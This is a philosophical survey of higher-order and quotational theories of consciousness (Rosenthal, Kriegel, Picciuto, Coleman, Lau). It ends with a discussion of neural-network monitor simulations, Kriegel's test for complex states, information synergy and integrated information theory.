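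The researchers' own model suggests a different reading. It assumes that signals from unattended places vary more from moment to moment, and that a person sees a pattern whenever the signal passes a threshold, which is the same for attended and unattended places. A more variable signal passes it more often. Lau and Brown call the threshold higher-order because the brain has to set it by keeping track of its own signals. But on the trials when people said they saw something, the first-order signal was above the threshold. F could therefore have been strong enough on those trials, even though it was no stronger on average. On this reading, the experiment doesn't show a mismatch between F and H.

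Lau and Brown's last example is peripheral vision, which seems to them more colourful and detailed than signals from the edge of the retina would allow. They admit that this is their least decisive case, because it depends on introspection. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, people who briefly saw twelve letters felt they had seen all of them clearly, but could report only about four. Lau and Brown similarly suggest that H might represent a person as vividly seeing every letter without representing which letters they are. A part-whole theorist can reply that F did contain the letters, because people could report any four if a cue came immediately after the display.

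If Lau and Brown are right about any of these cases, the experience follows H when F is weak or absent. This would support Rosenthal's or Brown's view and count against any theory that requires an adequate F. The table shows what each theory implies about mismatch and targetless representation.

| Theory | H misdescribes F | H has no F to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Experience follows H | Same experience as if F existed |
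| Brown | Experience follows H, which is itself the phenomenally conscious state | Same experience as if F existed |
| Gennaro | No conscious state, though how exact the match must be is unclear | No conscious state |
| Van Gulick | No "problematic" mismatch, but he doesn't define the term | Impossible, since the global state must include F |
| Carruthers | Apparently excluded, but the mind-reading system could misuse F | Impossible, since F carries the higher-order content |
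| Kriegel | Possible, and binding doesn't settle what the person experiences | No W, so no conscious state |
| Kidd | Impossible in our world, though logically possible | Impossible in our world, though logically possible |

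## 2011 to 2026: Quoting the first-order state instead of describing it

In most of the theories so far, H describes F and so can describe it wrongly. A quotation refers to something without describing it. In the sentence "'Swan' has four letters", the quotation marks refer to the word by enclosing it. The writer doesn't describe the word as, say, the English name of a large white bird, and so can't misdescribe it. Vincent Picciuto in 2011 and Sam Coleman in 2015 each proposed that conscious states work like quotations, with a higher-order state that contains F and displays it.

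### Concepts that contain experiences

The idea came from a debate about how people think about their own experiences. In *Thinking About Consciousness* (2002), David Papineau suggested that the concept we use to think about an experience contains that experience. As Picciuto explains, the concept has the form "the experience ___", and an experience the person is having or imagining fills the blank. When I think about what it is like to see a swan, part of my thought is a visual experience of a swan.

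Papineau wanted to defend physicalism, the view that everything is physical, against arguments like the one Frank Jackson based on the story of Mary. Mary knows all the neuroscience of colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn a new fact, which suggests that not all facts are physical. On Papineau's account, she gains only a new concept for a brain state she already knew about. She couldn't have had that concept earlier, because it contains an experience of red.

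Balog (2012) defends a similar account in *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem*. She jokes that we could put a cat between quotation marks and everyone would take the result to refer to cats. Papineau had given up the quotational version by 2007, though he still thought experiences help constitute our concepts of them.

For Papineau and Balog, an experience is already conscious before anyone quotes it. Picciuto's proposal is that quoting is what makes it conscious.

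### Picciuto's theory step by step

Suppose I see a white swan. First, an unconscious visual perception, F, represents the swan as white. Then my mind applies a concept of the form "this state ___", and F fills the blank. The resulting thought, W, is the conscious state. Its two parts are F and the mental quotation marks, which play the role of H. In his doctoral dissertation, *Consciousness and Mental Quotation*, Picciuto gives the slogan "to be conscious is to be mentally quoted".

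A person needn't also think that the perception is theirs. Picciuto suggests that the mind-reading system may treat every state it receives as the person's own. Whether the frame "this state ___" is innate or learned, a person can have it without having had the experience that fills it. Mary already has the frame, because she has been quoting her perceptions of black and white all her life. She gets her first perception of red to put in it when she is outside the room. If she then reflects on what seeing red is like, she quotes the conscious state in turn.

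Picciuto defends extending Papineau's idea on the grounds that nobody has shown that quotational concepts can quote only conscious experiences. That leaves room for the extension but gives no reason to make it. A better argument is that it would be odd for the mind to have a special kind of concept just for introspection, and less odd if the same kind of concept had a part in every conscious perception.

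Picciuto's main reason is that a mismatch can't arise. Kriegel's H has its own content before binding joins it to F, so the two can conflict, for example by specifying different shapes. In Picciuto's account, nothing represents F until the quoting begins. Only F specifies a shape, so a quoting thought that specified a square would have to contain a perception of a square. He concludes that misrepresentation is "theoretically impossible", whereas Lycan had argued only that it may be rare.

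The quoting account also avoids a problem that Kobes's theory had with causal accounts of content. The thought refers to F by containing it, so F doesn't have to cause the thought.

But the guarantee covers only what F supplies. A newspaper can print a minister's exact words under the headline "Minister threatens to resign" when the words contain no threat. Similarly, if the mental frame were "this perception of a square ___", it could misdescribe a perception of a circle. Picciuto's frame avoids this error because it adds only that the state belongs to the person, which is true of any state her brain can quote.

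### Coleman's complaint about other theories

Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, starts from a different worry. He thinks Rosenthal can answer the mismatch objection by letting H alone determine how things seem, but argues that this answer cuts people off from their own perceptions.

Coleman imagines a blindsight patient whose visual cortex represents a red bus. Surgeons restore her ability to have higher-order thoughts about that part of her visual field, and she has an experience of a red bus. Then something destroys the perception while the thought about it continues. On Rosenthal's theory, her experience stays exactly the same. She can't be conscious of the perception, because it no longer exists. But if losing it made no difference to her experience, Coleman says, it contributed nothing before. So even when everything was working, she was never conscious of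 her perception, and it only seemed to her that she had one.

Coleman (2018), in *The merits of higher-order thought theories*, adds an analogy. A tiny camera films a purple canvas in a gallery, and a projector throws a lifelike three-dimensional image of the canvas back onto it. A prankster steals the canvas, and the gallery keeps projecting the recording. A visitor who comes before and after the theft sees exactly the same thing each time. On the second visit she sees only a projection, so that is all she saw on the first visit too, although the canvas was there behind it.

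Coleman makes the same complaint about Kriegel, who held in 2009 that an experience has whatever qualities it represents itself as having. Kriegel can reply that his W is a complex, which can't survive the loss of F. Coleman answers that indirect representation doesn't require the parts to stay together. If an Apple employee used a picture of Steve Jobs to represent the company, unaware that he had just left for Microsoft, she would still have represented Apple. Likewise, H could still represent W by way of F after F had gone. This counts against a theory on which indirect self-representation is enough for consciousness, but not against one that also requires F and H to be integrated at the time, as Kriegel's version 10 does.

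The gallery argument depends on the visitor seeing the projection. On Rosenthal's theory, nobody is ordinarily aware of H, so H may be more like light than a projection. Light from a star can keep reaching us for years after the star has burned out, with no change in what an astronomer sees, but this doesn't show that astronomers never see stars.

Rosenthal replied in 2018 that H is the thought that I am in a certain state. It therefore makes me aware of myself, and I certainly exist, even if I am wrong about which state I am in. In the same way, I can be aware of a table and wrong about its colour. This gives the awareness an object that exists, but Coleman wanted the object to be the perception. Coleman claims only to have found a reason to look for another theory, not to have refuted Rosenthal. Rosenthal suspects that anyone who finds the reason compelling has already assumed that F can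 be conscious without H.

### Embedding in place of representation

Coleman's own theory uses an idea that he traces through Kriegel and Eddy Zemach to John Searle. If someone paints "under construction" on a bridge, a driver who reads the words understands that the bridge is under construction, although neither word stands for the bridge. The bridge itself fills the place of the subject. Kriegel thinks the bridge represents itself in this "display sentence". Coleman follows Searle in thinking that the bridge doesn't need to represent anything, because it is already there.

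For Coleman, H is a frame of the form "This state is present: '___'". A person is conscious of a perception of a red bus if and only if the perception itself fills the gap. The frame supplies all the awareness, and F supplies all the sensory content. Each could exist without the other, but a conscious experience occurs only when F is in the frame, so the two form a complex by Kriegel's test.

To show why such a frame can't misrepresent F, Coleman compares ways of reporting what someone called Florence shouted at him yesterday. If he repeated her words, he might get them wrong. If he played a recording, someone could have altered it, and if he asked Florence to shout again, she might change the wording. But if he could travel back in time and say "She said this:" just as she began to shout, her own utterance would complete the report, so the report couldn't differ from what she said.

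Coleman thereby rejects the premise in Lycan's argument for higher-order theory that being aware of something requires representing it. If he is right, the old obstacle to self-representation doesn't arise, because nothing in W represents either W or F. *Natural Acquaintance* (Coleman 2019) presents the theory as a naturalistic account of something close to acquaintance. Philosophers who believe in acquaintance usually leave it unexplained, as something basic. Coleman explains the person's direct contact with her perception as an ordinary relation between a part and a whole.

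### Which state is conscious?

Picciuto and Coleman agree that F is part of a larger higher-order state. Picciuto says the larger state is conscious, while Coleman says the person is conscious only of F and the frame remains unconscious.

Coleman argues that Picciuto's answer leads to a dilemma. If the quotation marks are part of the conscious state, the person must be conscious of them. Then either another set of quotation marks encloses them, and so on without end, or something can be conscious without being quoted, which contradicts the theory. Coleman assumes that a person is conscious of every part of a conscious state, a step Gennaro called a fallacy. Picciuto can say that the whole thought is conscious although its quotation marks aren't, but he would then have to explain, as Kriegel does in version 10, why awareness of F should make anything larger than F conscious.

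Kriegel had dismissed this kind of structure when he discussed Kobes's theory, objecting that ordinary experience gives no sign of it. Coleman has a good answer, since on his theory the frame contributes nothing to what the experience is like, so we shouldn't expect to notice it, whatever it contains. Kriegel's worry about a conscious life on the "second floor" has some force against Picciuto, whose conscious state refers to a perception, but less against Coleman, whose conscious state is F, which is about the bus.

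Picciuto and Coleman also differ over what quoting does. Picciuto's quotation marks refer to F and represent it as the person's own state, whereas Coleman's frame does neither. Picciuto writes that the quoting thought "displays or activates" F, and Coleman takes this to mean that F itself changes when it becomes conscious. That is a lot to infer from one word. Still, Picciuto doesn't say whether F changes, and Coleman firmly denies that it does.

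Coleman can deny it because he believes that qualities such as the redness of red are basic features of the physical world, which can exist without anyone experiencing them. Zottoli (2023) explains Coleman's view in *Consciousness, Presentation, and (Self)Representation*, a doctoral thesis that Coleman helped to supervise. David Chalmers calls this view panqualityism. On this view, the redness is already in F before quoting starts, and the frame only makes someone aware of it.

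Gennaro and Rosenthal use H to explain why wine tastes different after a wine-tasting course. Coleman can't do this because his frame applies no concepts to the taste, so on his account the course must have changed F. He accepts this but leaves the details for later.

### What containment would be in a brain

Picciuto asks whether "containing" is only a metaphor. He allows that one brain state may not lie inside another in space, but the important point for him is that a quotation can't exist without the thing it quotes. He points out that writers could have marked quotation by underlining a word or putting a "q" in front of it, and neither mark would enclose the word.

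This is true of written language but less helpful for understanding the mind. An underlined word refers to itself because writers and readers follow a rule, but nobody reads the brain. Picciuto has described what containment must achieve but has not yet explained how neurons achieve it.

Coleman, whom Zottoli quotes, means "a physical embedding, on some level of brain organization". He draws on the neurologist Todd Feinberg's idea of a nested hierarchy. When I recognise my grandmother, early visual areas detect edges and colours, and later areas respond to faces. On Feinberg's view, the early activity remains part of the perception even after it has triggered the later activity, so the perception extends across many regions. Coleman suggests that F could similarly be activity in the visual cortex, with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex supplying the frame and fibres between the two joining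 them into one large state.

These are the same regions Kriegel chose, and recordings that supported one theory would largely support the other. Coleman's theory fits one Cogitate result better, because an empty frame needn't carry the information about a face's direction that was missing from the prefrontal recordings. The short duration of the prefrontal signals is as much a problem for Coleman's theory as for Kriegel's, because the frame would have to last as long as the experience.

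Coleman concedes that he has no detailed account of the frame's functional role. He compares his theory to the idea of a teleporter, which we can distinguish from a train or a spaceship without knowing how to build one. Rosenthal objects that unless we can understand mental quotation independently of the closeness it is supposed to provide, Coleman has only stipulated that closeness. Zottoli replies that embedding does give an independent account, because we already understand how parts make up a whole.

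But being a part of something isn't enough for display. A printed sentence contains ink, but it usually isn't about ink. The large brain state that contains F also contains blood vessels and sodium ions, and nobody is aware of those just by being conscious. Coleman would say that the frame uses F, but not the sodium, for display. That may be so, but then the use explains the awareness, and he hasn't worked out that part of the theory.

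Levine made a similar objection in 2006 to theories that put experiences inside concepts. He distinguished a state's physical presence in a thought from its cognitive presence to the thinker, and saw no reason why the first should produce the second. According to Zottoli, Mihálik raised the same problem for Coleman in 2022. Even if qualities like redness are basic, we can apparently imagine someone whose brain embeds them exactly as Coleman describes but who is aware of none of them.

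Zottoli first answers that the imagined case makes no sense unless we experience awareness itself. If there is only the redness, and it is there in both cases, nothing is missing from the second. This seems wrong, because Coleman himself holds that a blindsight patient can have the redness in her visual cortex and feel nothing. The imagined person could lack whatever she lacks. Zottoli's better suggestion is that Coleman could treat his theory as a hypothesis about what produces awareness in our world, and accept that embedding might not produce it in every conceivable world.

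Another objection is that a quotation works only for a reader who is already aware of the quoted words, so quotation can't explain awareness. Coleman replies that Newton's critics thought only something with a mind could tend towards another body, and physicists did well to ignore them. But although Newton couldn't say what gravity was, he had an equation that predicted the orbits of the planets, and Coleman's theory has nothing comparable.

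### A copy or the same token?

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "swan" is a type, and each time somebody writes it, they produce a new token. Ordinary quotation relies on copying. If I quote a word from your letter, I write a new token of it, and the original stays in your letter.

Both quotational theories require the thought to contain the original first-order state rather than a copy. Picciuto insists that the quoting thought contains "not a representation of M, but M itself", where M is F. Coleman agrees, and here he differs from Balog, who holds that a token experience in a thought usually stands for a type. Coleman's first three ways of reporting Florence's words use a copy, and all three can misreport them.

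Rosenthal thinks either option needs an explanation that nobody has given. If H contains a copy, some mechanism must ensure that the copy matches the original. If H contains the original, someone has to explain how a single quality can belong both to the perception and to the thought about it.

The second demand seems easier to meet than Rosenthal suggests, at least if H is a frame. A front door belongs to a house and also to the street, because the house is part of the street. F can belong to the visual system and to W in the same way. The harder problem is anatomical. Visual areas send signals to the frontal cortex, where cells respond with activity of their own. If that new activity filled the frame, the frame would contain a copy, or more likely a rough summary. For the frame to contain the original, activity at the back of the brain has to remain part of the conscious state for as long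 as the experience lasts.

A copy might be enough to explain experience. If a perfect duplicate of my perception of red filled the frame, nothing in Coleman's theory would make the experience different, since the duplicate would have the same qualities. The original would remain unconscious, but a theorist who wants to explain only what experiences are like could accept that. However, copying can go wrong, so she would have to say that mismatches between the experience and the original perception are possible but uncommon. Lycan held this position, and quotation was supposed to improve on it.

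### Quoting nothing, or the wrong thing

Coleman says that if a frame occurred with nothing in it, it would produce no experience, because awareness has to be of something, and "This state is present: '___'" isn't a complete thought. Some meditators report experiences of nothingness, but he suspects that they have a very diffuse sense of themselves or of the universe. Zottoli adds that it matters little whether Coleman is right, because even if an empty frame did produce a strange experience of nothing, no one could mistake it for seeing a red bus. Rosenthal's targetless thoughts were a problem because they were supposed to produce experiences just like ordinary ones.

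A critic could say that Coleman stipulates that F is present, much as Gennaro stipulates that F and H match. Coleman answers that display by its nature requires presence, whereas nothing about Gennaro's two states requires them to agree. This reply seems fair, because a gallery can hang the wrong label beside a painting but can't display a painting that is absent.

The frame also can't display the wrong token in the way that a thought can be about the wrong person, because it displays whatever is inside it. The person can still make errors afterwards, when she thinks about her experience. This is how Coleman explains the frightened dental patient, who feels something cold, briefly classifies it as pain, and reacts to the classification.

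Quotation can also mislead by leaving words out, which Coleman doesn't discuss. For example, a critic calls a film "a brilliant waste of a great cast", and the poster quotes only "brilliant" and "great". Each quoted word is accurate. If a frame could take in part of F and leave out the rest, an experience could differ from the perception behind it without misrepresenting anything. In Rosenthal's example of the shirts glimpsed in a crowd, a quotational theorist could say that the frame took in the redness without the shade. But then she would have to explain how a perception of crimson has a separate part that is merely red.

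Coleman considers a frame with a perverse content, "The qualitative opposite of this state is here: '___'". He says that if the frame contained a perception of red, the person would not see green. If the person experienced anything, it would be red, just as a sign beside a chasm saying that the geographical opposite is here can't make anyone see a mountain.

This protects the theory from mismatch, but it also means that the wording of the frame doesn't affect the experience. "This state is present" would produce the same experience as its opposite, so the awareness must come entirely from the embedding. It is then hard to see why the frame should count as a thought. Coleman partly agrees. He says that something as simple as a pointer might replace the words, and that readers may take his theory as one of either higher-order thought or higher-order perception.

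### Aware of the state as what?

Rosenthal's H makes me aware of myself as seeing red. A frame with no concepts can't do this, because it doesn't classify F as a seeing, as mine, or even as a mental state. F represents the bus as red, and on Coleman's theory that is all I am aware of when I am not introspecting.

One advantage of an empty frame is that it doesn't require babies and animals to have the concept of seeing, which they may not have. It also fits Coleman's own experience. In *Natural Acquaintance* he denies that we are acquainted with acquaintance itself, because he doesn't find it in his awareness and has no idea what it would feel like. Kriegel would say that Coleman has left out awareness of the experience, which Kriegel thinks is part of what every experience is like. Coleman, like Gennaro, doesn't think this awareness is part of what experience is like.

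But if I am aware only of what F represents, the theory begins to resemble Dretske's, which appeals only to a perception's availability to the rest of the mind. Coleman says that the frame displays F to the rest of the cognitive system and directs attention to it. Dretske could accept all of that as an account of how perceptions come to have wide effects. Coleman replies that display comes before these effects and explains them, and that it could in principle occur without them. We would then need a way to distinguish a displayed perception with no effects from one that no frame had embedded, which he doesn't provide.

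Picciuto's version keeps more of the original higher-order idea, because his quoting thought represents F as a state of mine. That makes it easier to see why the result should be awareness of a mental state. But Picciuto must also explain how the thought represents anything as mine, since containment alone doesn't explain this.

### Pointing instead of quoting

Like a frame, a pointer can serve as H without describing F. Hakwan Lau proposed a theory in 2008 on which H is a pointer with no sensory content of its own, and Ned Block recommended it in 2011 when he criticised Rosenthal. Block expressed the content of seeing a red square as "Probably (red square at 3:00)", where F supplies the red square and H supplies the "probably".

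Coleman agrees with Block that H should not repeat what F already represents, but he thinks Lau's theory still cuts people off from their perceptions. Lau explains blindsight as a case in which F is present but H treats it as absent, and some hallucinations as cases in which H treats random activity, or noise, as a real signal. In both, H determines how things seem to the person. Coleman also reads Lau as saying that blindsight is like having an experience of nothing, and he doubts that it is.

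Lau has since developed the idea as perceptual reality monitoring, a theory in which a mechanism in the brain classifies first-order activity as reflecting the world as it is now, the person's own imagination, or noise. Because the mechanism doesn't describe shapes, it can't misdescribe a circle as a square, though it can be wrong about whether the circle is really there. Quotation has no counterpart to this classification. Picciuto's blank can be filled by imagined states as easily as by perceptions, so the difference between seeing a swan and imagining one has to come entirely from F.

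Richard Brown's theory, to which he returned in a 2025 book, has often served as the main contrast to views that rely on a relation between H and F. His paper *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness* gives H the content "I am, myself, having this visual representation of red". F explains how the person sorts red things from green ones, and H explains what the experience is like, whether or not there is an F for the word "this" to refer to. Brown admits that the view is counterintuitive, but replies that so is the discovery in physics that there is no absolute simultaneity.

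If the first-order state disappeared while the higher-order state continued, the subject would notice no change on Brown's account and would stop having the experience on Coleman's. On Lau's account, the subject would still have an experience only if the mechanism misclassified whatever activity remained as a signal from the world.

A pointer and the state it points at are ordinarily two things, so Lau's theory isn't a part-whole theory as it stands. A part-whole theorist could borrow the pointer and require some process to integrate it with F, as Kriegel requires for his H. F would then determine which colours and shapes the person sees, so there could be no mismatch over those. This theorist would also have less to explain than Coleman, because neuroscientists already study how the brain estimates the reliability of its own signals, but nobody has yet proposed a way to look for the mental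 quotation marks in Coleman's theory.

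## 2007 to 2026: When a network's monitor and what it monitors form one state

To find out whether F and H are one state or two, an experimenter would want to cut the connection between them while leaving both in place. This is very hard in a brain, but in an artificial neural network it takes a few lines of code. Such a network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Input units receive a stimulus, hidden units form patterns of activity that help turn it into an answer, and output units give that answer. During training, a program adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection until most of the answers are right.

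### A network that monitors another network

In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) used such networks to sketch how Rosenthal's theory might work in a machine. They began with Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith's 1993 point that what a network learns is knowledge in the network but not knowledge for the network. For example, Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network to complete statements such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto", and some of its hidden units came to respond to nationality, although nothing in the input labelled anyone as Italian or English. The network could use this distinction but had no way to register that it was doing so.

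Cleeremans and colleagues therefore added a monitor, a second network that takes the hidden activity of the first as its input. In their first simulation, the task network had 20 input units for the shapes of digits, 5 hidden units, and 10 output units for naming the digit. After each digit, the program copied the hidden pattern to the monitor, which had to reproduce the activity of all 35 units in the task network. The monitor learned slowly at first, but after 50 to 100 rounds of training it had reduced its errors by a larger proportion than the task network had.

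In the second simulation, the monitor bet on whether the task network's answer was correct. The idea came from experiments by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who asked people to wager on their own decisions and took good betting as a sign of awareness. This task network had 7 input units, like the segments of a digit on a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. The hidden units fed another 100 hidden units in the monitor, which had one output for a high bet and one for a low bet. The monitor was trained to bet high when the task network named the digit correctly and low when it didn't.

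The task network improved steadily over 200 rounds. The monitor bet well at the start, fell to chance at about round 40, and then improved again. Early on, the task network was nearly always wrong, so the monitor did well by betting low. Later the task network was usually right, and the monitor mostly bet high. At round 40 the answers were right about half the time, so betting mostly low or mostly high did no better than chance.

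The monitor's good bets don't show that it could tell the task network's good states from its bad ones. A gambler who notices only that a team has started winning can do well by backing it every week, without knowing anything about a particular match. The monitor was at chance just when that kind of strategy fails. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that it then began to search the hidden patterns for a better criterion. It may have, but the learning curves would look much the same if it had only switched from one habit of betting to the other.

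### Three later simulations

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, went on to model three of Persaud's experiments. One involved GY, a blindsight patient who could locate faint stimuli in his blind field but bet poorly on his answers. In the simulation, the task network had to reproduce its input, and the monitor used comparators instead of reading the task network's hidden units. Each comparator subtracted the activity of an output unit from that of the matching input unit. The smaller the differences, the better the task network had captured the stimulus.

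With clear stimuli, the networks were right 80 percent of the time and made a good bet (high on a correct answer or low on a mistake) 66 percent of the time. When the researchers added noise, accuracy fell only slightly, to 78.5 percent, but good bets fell to 48.5 percent. They interpreted this as matching GY's performance without awareness.

Their figures allow another reading, in which the low score came largely from the networks' tendency to bet low, even on most of their correct answers. With noisy stimuli, they bet high on 37 percent of their correct answers but on only 9 percent of their mistakes, so the bets still carried information about accuracy. With clear stimuli, the corresponding figures were 63 and 23 percent, so noise made the monitor less sensitive to the difference between correct answers and mistakes.

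The second simulation modelled people who learn the rules of an artificial grammar by memorising strings of letters. The researchers first trained both networks on random patterns, then erased everything the task network had learned but kept the monitor's weights. They then trained the task network on the grammar. After short training, the task network was right 72 percent of the time and the monitor bet well 56 percent of the time. After long training, the figures were 98 and 65 percent. The monitor's earlier learning carried over to the new material, though after long training it would have done much better by always betting high.

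Only the third simulation, of a card game with four decks, had a monitor that read hidden units. When this monitor learned slowly, betting improved later than deck choice, but when it learned quickly, the two improved together. Pasquali and colleagues nevertheless think this design captures less of what awareness involves, because the monitor's patterns depend too closely on the card task to represent how accurate the task network is.

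They describe these patterns as embedded in the task network's causal chain, whereas in 2007 they had called a monitor of the same kind "wholly independent" of that chain. Both descriptions can be right. The monitor is outside the chain from stimulus to answer because nothing it does affects the answer, but its activity depends on that chain. It resembles Rosenthal's H, which can be an effect of F without changing F.

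The researchers say that none of these networks is conscious. The networks are still useful for the dispute about parts, because everyone can agree on all their units and connections and then ask whether the monitor's state and the state it monitors form a further state, W.

### Cutting the connection

Let F be the pattern in the task network's hidden units at some moment, H the pattern it produces in a monitor like the 2007 one, and W the whole made up of F and H. By Kriegel's definition, W is a complex if it could cease to exist while F and H both survive, and a mere sum if it couldn't.

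*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) comes closest to a real experiment. Phua built software agents that move around a small grid, see a blurred cue, report which of two kinds it was, and state how confident they are. Each agent has a workspace with four memory slots and a "self-model" that reads the workspace and some of the agent's other internal signals. When Phua removed the self-model, accuracy barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.2 percent. But the share of comparisons in which the agents were more confident in a correct answer than in a mistaken one fell from 92 percent to 50 percent, which is chance.

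Phua compares this to blindsight, but much of the result followed from how the agent was wired. The agent's report came directly from the workspace, and its confidence came only from the self-model. Without the self-model, the confidence unit had nothing to respond to and gave about the same value every time. When Phua instead silenced the workspace and left the self-model running, confidence again fell to chance.

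The test in Kriegel's definition requires both H and what H is about to remain. Neither operation meets this requirement, because removing the self-model destroys H, and silencing the workspace destroys much of what H is about. In the Brussels network, a programmer could keep both by cutting the connections from F to H and, at the same moment, fixing the monitor's units at their current values. Nothing travels back from the monitor to F, so both patterns of activity would stay exactly as they were.

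Whether the monitor's pattern would still be H depends on what makes it represent F. None of these researchers applied the test, so the conclusions below are inferred from Kriegel's definitions.

Suppose that the pattern represents F because F is producing it. After the cut, F no longer produces it, so it no longer represents F. Kriegel holds that representing F is essential to H, so H is gone even though the monitor's units haven't changed. W has lost one of its parts, and the pair was a mere sum.

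Now suppose the pattern gets its content from the monitor's training. The program adjusted the monitor's weights until this pattern accompanied correct answers, so it means something like "the task network is right", whatever causes it today, just as a stopped clock still reads ten past four although nothing is driving its hands. On this theory, both F and H survive the cut. If W needed a working connection, only W is lost, which means it was a complex.

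So two theories of content lead to opposite conclusions about the same wiring and the same cut. Looking more closely at the network wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both theorists already know everything about how it works.

The grammar simulation suggests that a purely historical theory may leave something out. There the monitor kept its weights while the task network started afresh, so the monitor's training hadn't tied it to any particular state of any particular network. Perhaps training determines how H represents a state, while the present connection determines which state it represents. H would then keep only part of its content after the cut, much as a "sold" sticker that falls off a painting still means "sold" but no longer applies to that painting. A theorist would have to decide which part was essential to H before the test could give an answer.

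Even if H survived the cut, an extrinsic theorist could still describe W as two states with a causal relation between them.

### Adding feedback

Some theories of human metacognition also include a connection from the monitor back to what it monitors. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains that the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished two flows of information in 1990. When someone tries to remember a name, monitoring carries information upward about how close the memory seems, and control carries a decision downward about whether to keep searching. A programmer could add a control connection to the Brussels network, so that low confidence would make the task network keep processing the digit.

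This changes the verdict for anyone who thinks present causes fix content. Cutting the upward connection still destroys H. But if the programmer cuts only the downward connection, the digit still causes F and F still causes H, so both keep their content. If W requires the whole loop, W ends while its parts survive, so it was a complex. The downward connection can join F and H because H represents F without it.

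The result depends on how H affects F. Gennaro thinks H changes what F represents by applying concepts to it. If so, cutting the downward connection would change the content of the task network's state, and the F that belonged to W would no longer exist. On this view, W would be a mere sum after all.

| Connection cut | If present causes fix content | If training fixes content |
|---|---|---|
| F to H | H is lost, so this cut doesn't make W a complex | Both survive, so W can be a complex |
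| H to F, where H doesn't affect what F represents | Both survive, so W can be a complex | Both survive, so W can be a complex |
| H to F, where H helps to fix what F represents | F is lost, so this cut doesn't make W a complex | Doesn't arise |

The last row gives an odd result for the theory of present causes. If F and H depend on each other so closely that neither could be what it is alone, the definition puts them in the same class as a shoe and the Eiffel Tower. I think the definition is at fault, because it relies on whether the parts could outlast the whole, which isn't a good measure of how closely they are joined.

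A connection may also run backwards only during training. In *MAPS*, Vargas Mazuera, Kastel and colleagues (2025), including Pasquali and Cleeremans, extended the monitor design to harder tasks, some with several agents. Here the monitor's errors can help adjust the task network's weights. But the team notes in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) that the system still did well on the artificial grammar when no training signal passed back through the monitor. For the question about W, such a training signal is part of F's history. After training, nothing need travel from H to F, and there may be no loop to cut.

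### What the pair can do that neither part can

Kriegel expects an integrated W to have causal powers that a mere sum lacks. A small example shows how a machine could have something like these powers.

Let F be 1 if the task network registers a flash of light and 0 if it doesn't, with both values equally likely. H is the monitor's reading of F and matches it 90 percent of the time. Another unit, D, switches on when F and H differ. F and H have four possible combinations.

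| F | H | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | off | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | on | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | on | 0.05 |

D is on with probability 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. If F is 1, the probability that D is on is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, which is still 0.1, and it is the same if F is 0. F alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about D. The same calculation gives 0 bits for H alone.

If we learn both F and H, we know for certain whether D is on. Together they carry all the information there is to have about D:

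−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

Information theorists call this synergy. According to *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), the standard case is the exclusive-or gate, which switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. D is such a gate, except that its inputs usually agree. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) offered a general way to separate synergy from redundancy, which is information that several sources each provide. Here neither source provides any information alone, so nothing is redundant and all 0.469 bits are synergy.

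D also usefully detects the monitor's mistakes. But the example doesn't show that F and H form a single state, let alone a conscious one. Many staircase lights have one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Whether the light is on depends on whether the two switches are in the same position, so you can't tell from one switch alone. The pair of switches has the same kind of joint power as F and H, but it doesn't represent anything about itself. The comparators in the blindsight simulation subtract one number from another, which also doesn't require representing the subtraction or the system that performs it.

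The amount of synergy also varies in the wrong direction. If the connection between F and H is cut and H becomes a random bit, F and H differ half the time and together carry 1 full bit about D, the maximum. If H is instead always right, D never switches on and the pair carries 0 bits. Synergy measures how D depends on both F and H, not whether they are connected to each other.

A better candidate would be a power that disappears when the connection between F and H is cut. The ability to bet well is one such power, since the monitor can't match its bets to the task network's answers without information about them. But Rosenthal's two separate states would also lose this ability if the connection between them were cut, so it gives no reason to count F and H as one state.

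### The complexes of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi has developed since the early 2000s, also says that consciousness requires a complex. Its definition is mathematical and makes no mention of persistence or representation. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, set out how to find a complex:

1. Choose a set of units in their current states and hold everything outside the set fixed.
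2. Work out which past state and which next state of the set its current state picks out most strongly.
3. Divide the set into parts and replace the signals between them with random noise, cutting each part's inputs, its outputs or both.
4. Measure how much less strongly the set now picks out its past and its next state, and keep the smaller of the two losses.
5. Repeat this for every possible division and find the weakest one, allowing for the number of connections that each division could cut. The loss there is the set's integrated information, written φₛ.
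6. Compare all the sets that overlap. The one with the highest φₛ is the complex, and the sets that overlap with it are not.

The loss in step 4 for the next state is p log₂(p ÷ q), where p is the probability of that state with the connections intact and q is its probability after the cut. For example, if a cut lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8, or about 0.76.

For several systems of four units, Marshall and colleagues calculated integrated information as a percentage of all the information that the system specified about its own past and next states. It was 48.1 percent when the units were evenly connected, 21.2 percent when they formed two close pairs with weak connections between them, and 10 percent when three were closely connected and the fourth was loosely attached.

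The direction of the cuts matters if the monitor receives signals from the rest of the system but sends none back. Cutting its outputs changes nothing, since it has none, so the loss is zero. By this standard, a part must both affect the others and be affected by them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states the general rule that φₛ is zero unless the system is strongly connected, which means that a signal from any unit can eventually reach every other.

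Signals in the Brussels networks run only forward, so no group of two or more units, including F's and H's units taken together, has any integrated information, whatever theory of content one accepts. This is a clearer result than Kriegel's test could give, though adding feedback to the networks could change it.

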